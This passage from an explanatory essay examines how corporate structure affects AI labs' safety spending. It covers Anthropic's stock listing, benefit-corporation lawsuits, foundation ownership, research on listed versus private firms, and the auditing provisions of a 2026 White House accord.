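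Delaware lets only shareholders sue over the balance, which excludes customers, employees and members of the public who might be harmed. At a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold, at its offer price, from about $22 billion of shares to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. A foundation concerned about AI safety could easily afford that, but it would still need evidence of a cut, and Anthropic's published accounts don't provide any.

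A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, as xAI, which started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, did in 2024, according to a 2025 CNBC report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation would make such a change harder at those companies.

People appointed to protect a mission can damage it by using their power badly. Fried and his coauthor Idan Reiter cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, as Gioino explains. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever overrode the board in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, since Altman stayed and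 most of the people who worried about safety left.

Two cases can't show that guardians usually fail, and both involved a sudden public confrontation. Anthropic's trustees have quieter options, such as asking every quarter how much compute safety teams requested and received. A chief executive who knows the trustees will ask might refuse fewer requests without being threatened.

### Listed, private and foundation-owned firms

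If quarterly reports and share prices cause managers to neglect the future, private companies should invest more than listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested substantially more, and increased their investment more when their opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts.

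This is good evidence that listing can discourage investment, but the private companies in the study were a poor match for AI labs. Most such companies have a few owners who also run the business, so managers and owners have little conflict. OpenAI is private but has many outside investors and thousands of employees with shares. The study also measured investment in physical and other fixed assets better than it measured investment in research. In *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Feldman and colleagues used tax returns and found nearly the opposite. Listed companies invested more overall, especially in research and development, and firms shifted investment towards research after they listed. One explanation is that stock markets are unusually willing to fund risky projects that a bank would not lend against.

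Safety may respond differently from research spending. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at listed American companies fell sharply and stayed lower after private equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. This is surprising because buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier linked to more injuries. Relief from quarterly pressure could explain the fall. But private equity firms also replace managers and watch the new ones closely, and either could make a workplace safer even if managers plan no further ahead.

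Anthropic went in the other direction and kept the same managers, so it may be a cleaner test if it keeps publishing safety's share of its R&D compute. It released one figure, for July 2026, before listing. A lower figure for July 2027 could be a sign of market pressure, but Anthropic would also have tens of billions of dollars more to spend on chips by then, which could reduce the share without any cut to safety compute.

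Companies owned by foundations are the nearest precedent for OpenAI. They are common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. This suggests that a foundation can protect work whose benefits come slowly, though it may also keep a bad manager in place.

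Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they were more profitable when there was more distance between the foundation and the company, for example because different people sat on their boards. Trustees who don't help to run a company can probably judge it more objectively. OpenAI has little of this distance because the boards of its foundation and company overlap almost completely. Anthropic's Trust is more distant from the company, but it has no economic stake and so receives no dividends that it could use to judge how well the company is doing. A structure that makes a company more profitable also may not make an AI lab more careful.

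### The White House accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

The board committee will probably make the least difference at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have one. At Meta and SpaceX it could be a real change, but the controlling founder can replace directors he is unhappy with. A committee that can see the safety budget and report publicly when it falls would still be useful, because Zuckerberg and Musk care about their reputations and their voting control doesn't let them stop press coverage.

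The outside auditor could add more, since no one who reports to the public currently checks how any lab divides its compute. This would take safeguards like those for financial audits. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 law made independent directors of listed companies responsible for hiring the auditor, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Under the accord, a lab would face no penalty for replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

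An auditor who checks only that a lab has a safety policy, a committee and an incident-reporting procedure could approve a lab that had just halved its safety team. To catch diversion, the auditor would need a record of the compute and staff each safety team had at the start of the quarter, what it requested, what it received and who approved any cut. Labs that budget compute every quarter, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI does, should already have most of this information.
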